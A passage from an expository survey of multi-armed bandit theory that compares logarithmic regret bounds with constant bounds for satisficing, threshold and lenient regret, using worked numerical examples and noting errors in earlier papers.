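For other kinds of noise, the average log-odds per reward takes the place of $\Delta_i^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the example, the formula gives about 691 tries of the poor arm at $T = 10^6$ and 1,382 at $T = 10^{12}$. Each try adds 0.2 to standard regret, for totals of about 138 and 276. The chance that an arm with mean 0.7 still has an average of 0.5 or less after $N$ tries is at most $e^{-0.02N}$, which at 691 tries is one in a million. That risk is just about acceptable with a million steps ahead. With $10^{12}$ steps ahead, wrongly dismissing such an arm could add a million times as much regret, so the learner needs twice the evidence.

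Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next* (a journal published the paper in 2019), reach the same bound in a few lines. Let $p$ and $q$ be the expected share of steps on which the learner takes the arm in the true world and in the second one. Their central inequality, applied to the Gaussian case, is

$$\mathbb{E}[n_i(T)]\, \frac{\Delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2} \;\ge\; p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

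with the second world's mean taken as close to $\mu^*$ as one likes. A good learner has $p$ near 0 and $1-q$ no larger than about $T^{a-1}$, so the right-hand side is roughly $(1-a)\ln T$. Dividing by the evidence per reward gives the bound, since $a$ can be as small as one likes.

The formula holds only in the limit of large $T$. At $T = 100$, $50 \ln T$ equals 230, which is more tries than there are steps, and it stays larger than $T$ until about step 280. Even the 691 is a long-run rate evaluated at one horizon, and it guarantees nothing for that horizon. Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on six arms that paid 1 with probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05, and its regret stayed below the Lai–Robbins line until $T$ was extremely large. They describe three phases. At first the learner takes all arms about equally often, and regret grows almost linearly. Then the differences between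 the arms begin to show. In the third phase, regret grows logarithmically, and further tries merely confirm which arm is best. With many arms, an application may end before the third phase begins.

### UCB1 and its growing satisficing regret

Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that need no more tries than their bound in the long run. These rules compare an upper confidence bound for each apparently inferior arm with the average of the current leader. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned the idea into a very simple algorithm, UCB1. After one try of each arm, it always takes the arm with the highest value of

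$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average so far and $n_i$ the number of times the learner has taken it. The second term shrinks when the learner takes the arm. While the learner leaves the arm alone, the term creeps up, because $\ln t$ keeps increasing.

Faure and colleagues explain the resulting rate with a noise-free case in which every average equals the true mean. After a long time, the good arm's upper bound is close to 0.7, and the poor arm's bound after $n$ pulls is $0.5 + \sqrt{2 \ln t/n}$. The poor arm's bound exceeds 0.7 whenever $n$ is below $50 \ln t$, so UCB1 pulls that arm just often enough to keep $n$ near $50 \ln t$, which is again the Lai–Robbins rate.

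When rewards are noisy but lie between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 takes an inferior arm at most $8 \ln T/\Delta_i^2 + 1 + \pi^2/3$ times on average, for any horizon $T$. After $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ tries, the margin UCB1 adds to the arm's average is at most half of $\Delta_i$, the gap between its mean and the best arm's. UCB1 can then take the arm only if its average is above its mean by more than the margin, or if the best arm's average is below its mean by more than its own margin. For given numbers of tries, each of these deviations has a probability of at most $t^{-4}$ at step $t$. Over all steps they add only a constant to the bound, so the logarithm comes from the tries needed to shrink the margin.

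UCB1 makes no use of a threshold $S$ and keeps testing every arm against the best one, including arms below $S$. Michel and colleagues conclude that each such arm $i$ adds satisficing regret of at least the order of

$$\frac{(S - \mu_i)\log T}{(\mu^* - \mu_i)^2}.$$

With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the long-run lower bound has this form with a factor of 2. In the two-arm example with $S = 0.6$, the earlier learner matches this rate. It takes the poor arm $50 \ln T$ times, so its satisficing regret doubles from 69 at $10^6$ steps to 138 at $10^{12}$.

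The denominator of the long-run formula uses each arm's distance from the best arm, so an arm adds most to satisficing regret when it lies as far below $S$ as the best arm lies above it. Michel and colleagues simulated twenty evenly spaced arms, with a best mean of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.8. By the formula, the sixteen arms below the threshold together add about 94 to satisficing regret each time the horizon becomes ten times longer. The arm at 0.75 is the closest below the threshold, but it adds less than the arm at 0.65 because each pull falls only 0.05 short. UCB1's satisficing regret did keep growing in the simulations.

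The Lai–Robbins bound applies to UCB1 and every other learner that meets their condition, so any such learner takes each arm below $S$ more and more often, and its satisficing regret grows without limit. A learner with constant satisficing regret must therefore do badly by the standard measure on some problems, as when it settles on the arm at 0.65 and never finds the one at 0.7.

### What the learner gains from a known value

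Standard regret would stop growing logarithmically if the learner observed every arm's reward at every step, including those of the arms it did not take. Faure and colleagues show that it could then follow the highest average, because all the averages would become accurate whatever it chose. Each inferior arm would add less than $1/\Delta_i$ to standard regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the Gaussian example, a direct calculation gives a total of about 5, and any regret beyond that arises because the learner can learn about an arm only by taking it.

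A learner that sees only the chosen arm's rewards can sometimes avoid this growing regret if it knows the right reference value in advance. The Lai–Robbins argument requires a possible case in which the poor arm's mean is higher than the best arm's actual mean. A learner that knows the best mean is 0.7 can rule out every such case, because no arm can have a mean of, say, 0.71. Garivier and colleagues note that the bound becomes void when no possible arm has a mean above $\mu^*$.

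The learner must still rule out the possibility that the two arms are swapped, so that the poor arm has mean 0.7 and the good arm has mean 0.5. It can check this by taking the good arm, which adds no regret. When the best mean was unknown, the learner had to rule out a possibility that concerned only the poor arm, and gathering each piece of evidence about that arm added regret.

Knowing only the distance between the arms does not help in this way. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, prove it with one arm that always pays 0 and a noisy arm whose mean is either $\Delta$ or $-\Delta$. The learner knows $\Delta$ but not its sign. Taking the safe arm gives no information about the noisy one, so a learner that drops the noisy arm after a run of bad luck will never discover the mistake. In at least one of the two cases, its regret after $T$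 steps is at least

$$\frac{\ln(T\Delta^2/2)}{4\Delta}.$$

For $\Delta = 0.2$, that is about 12 after a million steps and 30 after $10^{12}$. The constant factor is smaller than in the Lai–Robbins result, but the growth is still logarithmic.

### Testing against a fixed line

The idea of using a known value is about as old as the logarithmic bound. Bubeck and colleagues credit it to two papers that Lai and Robbins published in 1984. In the first, the learner knows both arms' distributions but not which arm has which. In the second, there may be more arms, and the learner knows some value between the largest mean and all the others. It tests statistically whether each arm's mean is above or below that value, and its regret stays bounded. The early work left open how large the bounded regret has to be and when it is possible at all.

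Bubeck and colleagues start with two arms and a learner that knows both $\mu^*$ and $\Delta$, so it knows the two means but not which arm has which. The learner sets a cutoff halfway between the means, at $\mu^* - \Delta/2$, and takes each arm once. Before each later choice, it checks whether the higher of the two observed averages is above the cutoff. If so, it takes that arm; otherwise, it takes both arms once. In the two-arm example, the cutoff is $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$, the same as the threshold $S$.

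This rule can recover from a bad start. If early luck puts the poor arm's average above 0.6 and the good arm's below it, the learner stays with the poor arm. But further rewards pull that arm's average towards 0.5, and eventually it falls below 0.6. The learner then tries both arms, which gives the good arm the tries it needs to recover. Simon's seller could not do this, because accepting an offer ended the search.

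The proof counts how often the learner takes the poor arm. One try comes from the start. Others come while the poor arm's average is above the line. For that to happen after $n$ tries, the average must be off by more than $\Delta/2$, which has a probability of at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$. The expected number of such tries is therefore at most

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} e^{-n\Delta^2/8} \;\le\; \frac{8}{\Delta^2}.$$

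The remaining tries occur when both averages are below the line and the learner takes both arms. Each of them has a partner, a try of the good arm made when the good arm's average was too low, and the same sum limits those to another $8/\Delta^2$. Multiplying the total by the cost $\Delta$ of each try gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; \Delta + \frac{16}{\Delta} \quad\text{for every } T.$$

In the example, the poor arm is tried at most 401 times, so standard regret is at most 80.2 and satisficing regret at most half of that. The true figure must be much lower, because with the exact Gaussian probabilities each sum is about 50 instead of 200, which lowers the bound on standard regret to about 20.

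The bound does not depend on the horizon because the learner compares each arm with a fixed reference value, and an arm's average can be on the wrong side of that value only a limited number of times. UCB1 raises the upper bound of an unplayed arm as rounds pass, even without new data from that arm. Here, the learner leaves an arm unplayed for as long as the other arm's average stays above the reference value.

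Some regret is unavoidable even with this much knowledge. Bubeck and colleagues compare two worlds in which the arms have swapped places. Even a learner that sees both arms' rewards at every step will sometimes guess wrong early on, and in one of the worlds its regret over a long horizon is at least of order $1/\Delta$. With their constants, this is about 1.2 in the example. The simple rule's dependence on $\Delta$ therefore can't be improved, though the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

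A practical weakness of the rule is that the learner has to know $\Delta$ fairly well. Suppose it knows only that the arms differ by at least 0.02 and sets the line 0.01 below the best mean, at 0.69. The poor arm is easy to reject, but the good arm's average repeatedly falls below the line by chance. The same proof then gives a bound of about 4,000, almost all of it from these chance drops. The problem is worse with more than two arms, because whenever all the averages are below the line, the learner tries every arm, even those with very low averages.

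To deal with both weaknesses, Bubeck and colleagues have the learner pick at random when no average is above the line, with probabilities inversely proportional to the square of each average's distance below $\mu^*$. Arms that look hopeless get few of these tries. If the learner knows $\mu^*$ and some $\varepsilon$ no larger than the smallest positive $\Delta_i$ (and at most 1), its regret is at most

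$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\left(\Delta_i + \frac{32}{\Delta_i}\ln\frac{5}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

In the two-arm example, this bound is about 515 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 883 for $\varepsilon = 0.02$. It is worse than the simple rule's bound when the learner knows the distance exactly, but it less than doubles when the learner underestimates the distance by a factor of ten.

### When the learner knows only the best mean

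Bubeck and colleagues also claimed that knowing $\mu^*$ alone would leave a logarithmic term in the regret, at least for some distances between the arms. They have since added a note saying that the proof is wrong and that they do not know whether the theorem is true. When $\mu^*$ is known, regret can stay bounded for any fixed set of arms, as the 1984 work had already found. Garivier and colleagues give an explicit algorithm and bound.

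Their learner cannot place a line halfway between the arms, because it does not know where the second-best arm is. It starts with a generous tolerance below $\mu^*$ and tightens it as evidence comes in. After one try of each arm, an arm remains a candidate as long as

$$\hat\mu_i > \mu^* - \sqrt{\frac{4 \ln n_i}{n_i}}.$$

At each step the learner tries a random candidate, or every arm once if there are no candidates. The tolerance is much like UCB1's margin, but with $\ln n_i$ in place of $\ln t$. It changes only when the arm itself is tried, so a rejected arm does not become a candidate again merely because time has passed.

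In the two-arm example, the tolerance is 0.43 after 100 tries and 0.17 after 1,000. It falls below 0.2 at about 650 tries, which is roughly when an average of 0.5 stops being good enough. The best arm is safer. Its probability of failing the test after $n$ tries is at most $1/n^2$, and these probabilities add up to less than 2 over all $n$, so the learner expects fewer than two such false alarms however long it continues. For noise no wilder than a Gaussian of variance 1, the regret is at most

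$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\left(\frac{36\ln(17/\Delta_i)}{\Delta_i} + 3\Delta_i\right).$$

This comes to about 800 in the example, ten times the bound for a learner that also knows $\Delta$. Garivier and colleagues also prove that any learner that treats two identical arms alike has a regret of at least $\Delta/(\Delta^2 + 1/T)$, which approaches 5 here as $T$ grows. The upper bound for a learner that doesn't know $\Delta$ is larger than this lower bound by a factor of order $\ln(1/\Delta)$.

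A constant bound can still be large. The Lai–Robbins rate for standard regret in the example is $10 \ln T$, which reaches 80 after about 3,000 steps but 800 only after more than $10^{34}$ steps. This comparison is unfair to Garivier and colleagues because their bound is a loose guarantee, while the Lai–Robbins figure is a long-run rate. But even if their learner took the poor arm only 650 times, UCB1 in its noise-free form would need over 400,000 steps to take it as often. Knowing only $\mu^*$ may therefore make no difference over a horizon of ordinary length, although it makes a clear difference in theory.

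### The threshold as the reference value

In satisficing, $S$ takes the place of the line. Michel and colleagues make this connection explicitly and based their first satisficing algorithm on the methods of Bubeck and colleagues. If $S$ lies between the best mean and the second best, as in the two-arm example, the two problems differ only in how much regret each mistake adds. If several arms lie above $S$, it no longer separates the best arm from the rest, but it still separates acceptable arms from unacceptable ones, which is the only distinction satisficing regret depends on.

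Unlike knowing $\mu^*$, knowing $S = 0.6$ does not rule out the dangerous second world, since the neglected arm could still have a mean of 0.9. But a learner that stays with the 0.7 arm in that world has no satisficing regret, so it does not need to gather evidence to rule that world out. Its standard regret would still grow by 0.2 per step.

The learner must have $S$ from the start. If it instead estimated a threshold from its own data, for example as the midpoint between the two highest averages, it would have no more information than UCB1. If it also did well on every problem by the standard measure, the Lai–Robbins bound would apply, and its tries of each inferior arm would again grow like $\log T$. Needing $S$ in advance is a mild requirement for satisficing. Few people know the mean of the best option before they have tried any, but the operator of the cloud service who needs 99% of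 requests to finish in time knows that $S = 0.99$ before the first configuration goes live.

The operator may not know whether any configuration can exceed 99%, or by how much. A fixed line works only if some arm's mean is strictly above it. If $S$ equals the best mean, the best arm's average is below $S$ about half the time, however often the learner has taken it, so the argument that the errors add up to a constant no longer holds. Michel and colleagues point out that a tolerance like that of Garivier and colleagues fixes this case, so Feng and colleagues treat the results for a known $\mu^*$ as satisficing with the threshold at its highest attainable value. A fixed line above that value hurts the learner's performance. With a line at 0.75 in the two-arm example, both averages eventually settle below it, and the rule of Bubeck and colleagues alternates between the two arms forever.

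## Early measures of "good enough" in bandit problems, 2014–2022

Before anyone proved a constant bound on satisficing regret, researchers tried several other ways of building "good enough" into a bandit problem. *Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2014) applied the threshold to each reward instead of to the arm's mean. The learner is satisfied at a step if its reward is at least a cutoff $M$, and it tries to be satisfied as often as possible.

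### Counting the rewards that clear a cutoff

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a reward from arm $i$ is at least $M$, and let $p^*$ be the highest of these probabilities. Each choice of arm $i$ then adds $p^* - p_i$ to the regret. This is a standard bandit problem with rewards of 1 or 0, so the Lai–Robbins argument applies and the regret grows at least logarithmically in $T$.

Knowing $M$ does not prevent this growth. The learner can use the cutoff to decide whether a reward counts as a success, but not to decide what success rate is good enough. It still has to compare each arm's success rate with the highest one, which it does not know.

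In the two-arm example with means of 0.7 and 0.5, a cutoff of 0.6 gives success rates of 54% and 46%. Reverdy and Leonard's lower bound, which uses only whether each reward meets the cutoff, is about $79 \ln T$ tries of the poor arm. This is too high for a learner that also sees the size of each reward, which can try the poor arm only about $50 \ln T$ times. Both counts grow without limit as $T$ increases.

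Reverdy and Leonard also give an example in which counting successes and comparing means lead to different choices. One arm has a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of 12.1 and a standard deviation of 1. With $M = 12$, the volatile arm succeeds on 50.8% of tries and the steady arm on 54.0%. The table gives the expected regret of a learner that takes the same arm for 1,000 steps.

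| Arm taken throughout | Standard regret | Regret in number of successes | Satisficing regret with $S = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile, mean 12.2 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Steady, mean 12.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Satisficing regret is zero for both arms because both means are above 12. The steady arm does better on the count of successes, and for some purposes it is the better choice. After 1,000 steps, the volatile arm's total surplus over 12 per step has an expected value of 200, but in 95% of runs it lies between about −420 and 820. For the steady arm, the 95% range is 38 to 162. Reverdy and Leonard simulated a learner with each objective 100 times. The learner that counted successes did better in bad runs and had a similar average surplus.

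Whether the count is risk-averse, as they describe it, depends on the cutoff $M$. If $M$ is 13, above both means, the volatile arm succeeds on 47% of tries and the steady one on only 18%, so the count favours the volatile arm.

In *Threshold Bandits, With and Without Censored Feedback* (Abernethy, Amin and Zhu, 2016), the cutoff can change at every step, and the learner sees it before each choice. In one example, a delivery company must pick a route for each package given its deadline. Air travel is often faster but less predictable than the alternatives, so the best route for a tight deadline may not be the best for a loose one. The paper therefore compares the learner with a policy that picks the best arm for each cutoff.

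This sounds much harder than finding one best arm, but it hardly is if the learner always sees the full outcome, such as the actual travel time. A single travel time shows which deadlines the route would have met, so the learner can estimate the success rates for all of them from the same data. The estimates for all cutoffs together are about as accurate as an estimate for one. Abernethy and colleagues used this to prove a regret bound of the usual form, in which each arm contributes at most

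$$\frac{8 \log T}{\min_j \Delta_i(j)},$$

where $\Delta_i(j)$ is how far arm $i$'s success rate at cutoff $j$ falls below the best one, plus a constant for all arms together.

Learning is harder when the learner sees the outcome only after a failure. For example, a manufacturer may learn a supplier's exact quality only when the customer rejects the product. In the worst case, regret then grows with the number of different cutoffs, though it is lower if the cutoffs arrive in a favourable or random order.

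### Adding a required degree of belief

In the journal version of their paper, published in 2017, Reverdy and colleagues compared the mean with a threshold $S$ and added a second requirement, about how sure the learner should be. The learner has a prior belief about the arms and updates it after every reward. A choice of arm $i$ adds the shortfall $\max\{S - \mu_i, 0\}$ to the regret only if

$$\Pr(\mu_i > S \mid \text{data so far}) < 1 - \delta.$$

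With $\delta = 0$, the learner avoids regret only if it is certain that its arm meets the threshold. Gaussian noise never allows certainty in a finite time, so every shortfall counts, and the measure is the same as satisficing regret. With $\delta = 0.05$, a learner that is at least 95% sure its arm meets the threshold incurs no regret, even if it is wrong.

This measure can assign no regret when a high reward misleads the learner by chance. Suppose the learner starts with no information about the arms, $S$ is 0.6 and the noise has variance 1. A single reward of 2.25 makes it 95% sure that an arm's mean is above 0.6. The poor arm, whose mean is 0.5, gives a first reward at least that high about 4% of the time. The learner can then keep taking the poor arm without incurring regret for as long as it remains that confident.

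Reverdy and colleagues distinguished four problems, depending on $\delta$ and on whether the second-best arm also meets the threshold.

| Arms that meet $S$ | Certainty required ($\delta = 0$) | Some doubt allowed ($\delta > 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best | Regret grows at least like $\log T$ | Regret can stay bounded |
| Two or more | Regret grows at least like $\log T$ (mistaken) | Regret can stay bounded |

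When only the best arm meets the threshold, they treat the problem with $\delta = 0$ as a standard bandit, and their algorithm for it does not use $S$. The logarithmic bound is correct for a learner that does not know a value between the best and second-best means, but not for one that does.

For $\delta > 0$, they used earlier results on how many tries a learner needs to identify a good arm with probability $1 - \delta$. That number is of order $\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ for an arm at distance $\Delta$, or about 300 for $\delta = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, and does not depend on the horizon. They concluded that a learner willing to accept some doubt could stop exploring after a finite time.

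They also defined four matching problems for cases where individual rewards matter, as for an animal that needs every meal to be big enough. An arm is then satisfactory if it clears the cutoff $M$ with a probability above a set level $\Pi$. With $M = 12$ and $\Pi = 0.53$, only the steady arm in the earlier example qualifies. Unlike the 2014 count, this measure compares each success rate with a fixed number. If the rewards are Gaussian and the learner knows each arm's standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the condition is equivalent to

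$$\frac{\mu_i - M}{\sigma_i} > \Phi^{-1}(\Pi),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The left side is the mean of the rescaled rewards $(r - M)/\sigma_i$, so an algorithm for means works here too.

### A lower bound borrowed from a different problem

The mistaken claim concerns a learner that knows $S$, has at least two arms that meet it and counts every shortfall. Reverdy and colleagues stated that any policy for this problem must take each arm $i$ below $S$ at least about

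$$\frac{\log T}{D(\nu_i \,\|\, \nu_{(m)})}$$

times. Here $m$ is the number of arms that meet $S$, $\nu_{(m)}$ is the reward distribution of the worst of them, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one reward from arm $i$ provides.

They took this bound from a 1987 theorem by Anantharam and colleagues about a learner that tries to choose the $m$ best arms at every step. To apply it, they set $m$ to the number of satisficing arms and treated the two problems as equivalent. Michel and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this is an error, because a satisficing learner needs to find only one arm above the threshold, not all of them. They also proved a constant bound for any finite set of arms with at least one above $S$, which contradicts the earlier claim.

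Three arms with means of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.5 show the difference. With $S = 0.6$, two arms meet the threshold. A learner that must choose the two best arms at every step should choose those two. But if the third arm's mean were 0.66, the learner would lose 0.01 at every step by leaving it out. It therefore has to keep checking that arm, and by the theorem, it needs about $89 \ln T$ tries when the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. If the same bound applied to satisficing, the learner would have to try the 0.5 arm at least 1,228 times in a million steps, for a satisficing regret of at least 123.

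A satisficing learner does not need these checks. It can stay with the 0.7 arm, because the neglected arm's mean does not affect whether the 0.7 arm meets a fixed threshold $S$.

The claim may have looked plausible because the algorithm that Reverdy and colleagues designed for this problem also has logarithmic regret. It computes an upper limit for each arm's mean and takes any arm whose limit is above $S$. The limits rise with time, much as in UCB1, so a poor arm keeps becoming eligible. In a noise-free version of the three-arm example, the 0.5 arm remains eligible until the learner has taken it about $200 \ln t$ times by step $t$. UCB1-style exploration with the same margin would stop at about $50 \ln t$, because it compares the arm's upper limit with 0.7 instead of 0.6. The satisficing algorithm can therefore take this arm up to four times as often as one that looks for the best arm.

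The 2013 rule of Bubeck and colleagues avoids this because it compares an arm's average, not its upper limit, with the threshold. Michel and colleagues also cite a simple satisficing rule by Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, who proved in 2019 that its regret stays finite when the threshold lies between the best and second-best means.

### What the 2021 correction covered

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2021), in *Correction to "Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems"*, fixed a different mistake, in the proofs of their upper bounds. These proofs had to limit the chance that an arm's average reward is far from its mean, but the inequality they used does not account for how the number of tries depends on the rewards. A learner may abandon an arm after bad luck and continue with it after good luck, so the arm's average does not behave like the average of a sample whose size is fixed in advance.

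For the problem with $\delta = 0$ and several satisficing arms, a slightly wider upper limit was enough. The expected number of tries of an arm below $S$ is at most

$$\frac{8a}{(S - \mu_i)^2} \log T$$

plus terms that grow more slowly, where $a$ must be somewhat larger than 4/3. The bound is still logarithmic, with a larger constant.

The change matters more for $\delta > 0$, where the original upper bounds did not depend on $T$. The corrected ones grow like $\log \log T$. For several satisficing arms and noise of variance 1, the new bound on the number of tries is

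$$\frac{8}{(S - \mu_i)^2(1 - \varepsilon^2/16)} \ln\!\left(\frac{3 \ln((1+\varepsilon)T)}{\delta \ln(1+\varepsilon)}\right) + 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a free parameter between 0 and 4. For an arm 0.1 below $S$, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, it comes to about 6,090 tries at a million steps and 6,661 at $10^{12}$. Reverdy and colleagues concede that the bound now depends on the horizon but write that "in any realistic application the upper bound will effectively be constant". The numbers support them, although the bound is not constant in the mathematical sense.

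Limiting the learner's uncertainty is also weaker than limiting its total shortfall. The corrected proof shows that, after enough tries, the algorithm chooses a non-satisficing arm with probability at most $\delta$. If that probability stayed at 5% and the arm were 0.1 below $S$, the expected shortfall would rise by 0.005 per step, or 5,000 over a million steps. Michel and colleagues point out the same problem for a learner that identifies a good arm with high probability and then uses it forever.

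The correction lists new upper bounds for all four algorithms but, as Michel and colleagues note, does not mention the logarithmic lower bound for satisficing. That claim therefore remained in the literature until 2023.

### Settling for a near-optimal arm when time is short

Someone who cannot name a threshold in advance may still be content with an arm that is close to the best. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, which a journal published in 2022, studied this for a learner that cares more about early rewards than late ones. They multiply the loss at step $t$ by $\alpha^t$, where $\alpha$ is below 1, and define the discounted regret as

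$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \alpha^t (\mu^* - r_t)\right].$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, a loss 100 steps from now counts about a third as much as one today.

They also define a "satisficing regret at level $D$", which replaces $\mu^*$ with $\mu^* - D$. The definition has no $\max$, so rewards above $\mu^* - D$ offset rewards below it. Satisficing regret differs from ordinary discounted regret by exactly $D/(1-\alpha)$, so both measures rank any two algorithms the same way. The only reason to satisfice in this setup is the discounting, which reduces the value of finding the best arm after a long search.

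Their main example has a huge number of arms and no noise. Each arm has a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With $K$ arms, the learner's chance of having tried the best one after $t$ steps is at most $t/K$, so the learner is very unlikely to find it soon. But the learner can expect to find an arm with a reward of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ within about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, however many arms there are.

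Thompson sampling does very badly here because it never takes any arm twice. At each step, it draws a possible mean for every arm from the learner's current beliefs and takes the arm with the highest draw. With infinitely many arms, some untried arm always gets a higher draw than the best arm found so far. The algorithm therefore loses 1/2 per step on average, for a discounted regret of $1/(2(1-\alpha))$.

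Russo and Van Roy's satisficing Thompson sampling aims at an easier target, which in this example is the first arm that pays at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The learner tries new arms until it finds one and then stays with it. The search costs at most about $1/(2\varepsilon)$, because it takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tries and each loses about 1/2. The chosen arm then loses $\varepsilon/2$ per step on average, which adds at most $\varepsilon/(2(1-\alpha))$. The sum is smallest at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1-\alpha}$, where

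$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\alpha)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}.$$

This bound is 10 for $\alpha = 0.99$ and 100 for $\alpha = 0.9999$, compared with 50 and 5,000 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A more patient learner should set a higher standard, just as a more patient house seller should set a higher reservation price. The learner here can calculate the right standard because it knows how the arms' payments are distributed.

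In this example, $1 - \varepsilon$ is a fixed threshold because the learner knows that some arms yield almost exactly 1. In general, the target can depend on things the learner does not know, such as "the first arm within $\varepsilon$ of the best". The algorithm then draws a complete set of possible means from the posterior distribution and chooses the arm that would be the target if those were the true means.

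Russo and Van Roy's general bound depends on how much information the learner needs to identify its target arm, $\tilde A$. If $\tilde A$ has an expected reward within $D$ of the best, then

$$\text{satisficing regret at level } D \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\Gamma \cdot I(\tilde A; \theta)}{1 - \alpha^2}}.$$

The mutual information $I(\tilde A; \theta)$ measures how much the learner must find out about the unknown parameters $\theta$ to identify the target. The term $\Gamma$ is the squared loss per unit of information gained, averaged over time. The proof uses the fact that the learner cannot gain more information about the target than there is, so if each large loss brings a lot of information, the learner can have only a limited number of them.

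Finding the best of a million equally promising arms takes about 20 bits of information, and this number grows without limit as arms are added, whereas finding the first arm with a reward of at least 0.9 takes about 4.7 bits even with infinitely many arms. Russo and Van Roy extend the idea to a website with a vast number of advertisements. Each advertisement's revenue depends partly on known features, such as bright colours, and partly on an effect specific to that advertisement. A sensible target is the first advertisement that has the best features and a good enough specific effect. Ten yes-or-no features add at most ten bits to the information needed to find it. Russo and Van Roy also bound the regret of satisficing Thompson sampling with infinitely many noisy arms and prove a matching lower bound that applies to every algorithm.

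These results do not settle whether satisficing regret can stay constant. When rewards are bounded, discounting keeps total regret finite for any algorithm, even one that never learns. The bounds are also averages over arms drawn from the learner's prior belief, so they may not hold for a particular set of arms.

### Ignoring small gaps to the best arm

*Lenient Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits* uses no discounting and gives guarantees for each fixed set of arms. Merlis and Mannor's example is a service that recommends restaurants. Most people hardly notice small differences in quality, but a bad restaurant ruins the evening. Their measure ignores any arm whose gap $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Each choice of an arm with a larger gap can count as the excess $\Delta_i - \varepsilon$, the whole gap $\Delta_i$, or 1.

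If lenient regret counts only the amount by which an arm's shortfall from $\mu^*$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, it equals satisficing regret with $S = \mu^* - \varepsilon$. But the learner is given $\varepsilon$ and not $\mu^*$, so it does not know this threshold.

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The standard is the best mean minus $\varepsilon$, or 0.6, so the 0.7 arm meets it. If the other arm's mean were 0.85, the standard would be 0.75, and the 0.7 arm would fail. The learner can't distinguish these cases by sampling only the 0.7 arm, so it has to keep trying the other one. With a fixed $S$ of 0.6, the 0.7 arm would be good enough in both cases.

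Merlis and Mannor accordingly prove a logarithmic lower bound. In the Lai–Robbins argument, the learner had to rule out that a neglected arm was better than the best known arm. Here it has to rule out only that the neglected arm is better by more than $\varepsilon$, which takes less evidence. For arms that pay 1 or 0, each arm with a gap above $\varepsilon$ needs about

$$\frac{\ln T}{d(\mu_i,\, \mu^* + \varepsilon)}$$

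tries in the long run, where $d(p, q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such arms with means $p$ and $q$. In the example, this is about 62 tries after a million steps, compared with 158 for standard regret. The tolerance saves more than half of the tries, but their number still grows without limit.

The growth can stop if the best arm's mean is close to the highest possible reward. Merlis and Mannor assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no mean can be above 1. If $\mu^* > 1 - \varepsilon$, then no arm's mean can exceed $\mu^*$ by more than $\varepsilon$, and the learner does not need to rule out such an arm.

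In that case, the learner can use $1 - \varepsilon$ as a test value, which it knows from the start. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$. An arm adds lenient regret only if its mean is below $\mu^* - 0.2$, which is at most 0.8. An arm with a mean above 0.8 therefore never adds any, whatever the best mean is. The learner can use 0.8 to separate safe arms from those that can add lenient regret, just as it would use a known $S$. This works only because the means have a ceiling. If they could be arbitrarily large, as with unrestricted Gaussian rewards, no mean would be high enough to guarantee that an arm is safe.

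The learner does not know in advance whether any arm's mean reward is above the threshold, $1 - \varepsilon$. Merlis and Mannor's algorithm, a version of Thompson sampling called $\varepsilon$-TS, works in either case. An arm whose observed average is above $1 - \varepsilon$ gets that average as its score. Every other arm gets a random score, drawn as in Thompson sampling but rescaled so that it never exceeds $1 - \varepsilon$. Arms with averages above the threshold therefore always take priority over the rest. When there are no such arms, the algorithm explores much as Thompson sampling would, and its lenient regret is within a constant factor of the lower bound in the long run.

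The proof of constant regret for $\mu^* > 1 - \varepsilon$ resembles the one for a known reference value. Suppose the best arm has a mean of 0.9, another has a mean of 0.6, and $\varepsilon$ is again 0.2. While the best arm's observed average is above 0.8, the algorithm can take the 0.6 arm only if that arm's observed average is also above 0.8. This happens at most about 11 times in expectation, over any horizon. The best arm's average may fall below 0.8 by chance, but Merlis and Mannor show that the random draws return the algorithm to the best arm often enough for its average to recover, so these periods also add only a constant to the regret.

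Michel and colleagues compare this with their own result, in which regret stays constant whenever $\mu^* > S$, including when $S = \mu^* - \varepsilon$, even if $\mu^*$ is not near a ceiling. This is correct, but the learner must be given $S$. A learner given only $\varepsilon$ faces the logarithmic lower bound.

Merlis and Mannor simulated $\varepsilon$-TS and ordinary Thompson sampling with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, averaging over 50,000 runs. When the best mean was above 0.8, the lenient regret of $\varepsilon$-TS levelled off while that of Thompson sampling kept rising. When every inferior arm was at least 0.3 below the best, $\varepsilon$-TS also had lower standard regret, because the gap for every mistake then exceeded the tolerance.

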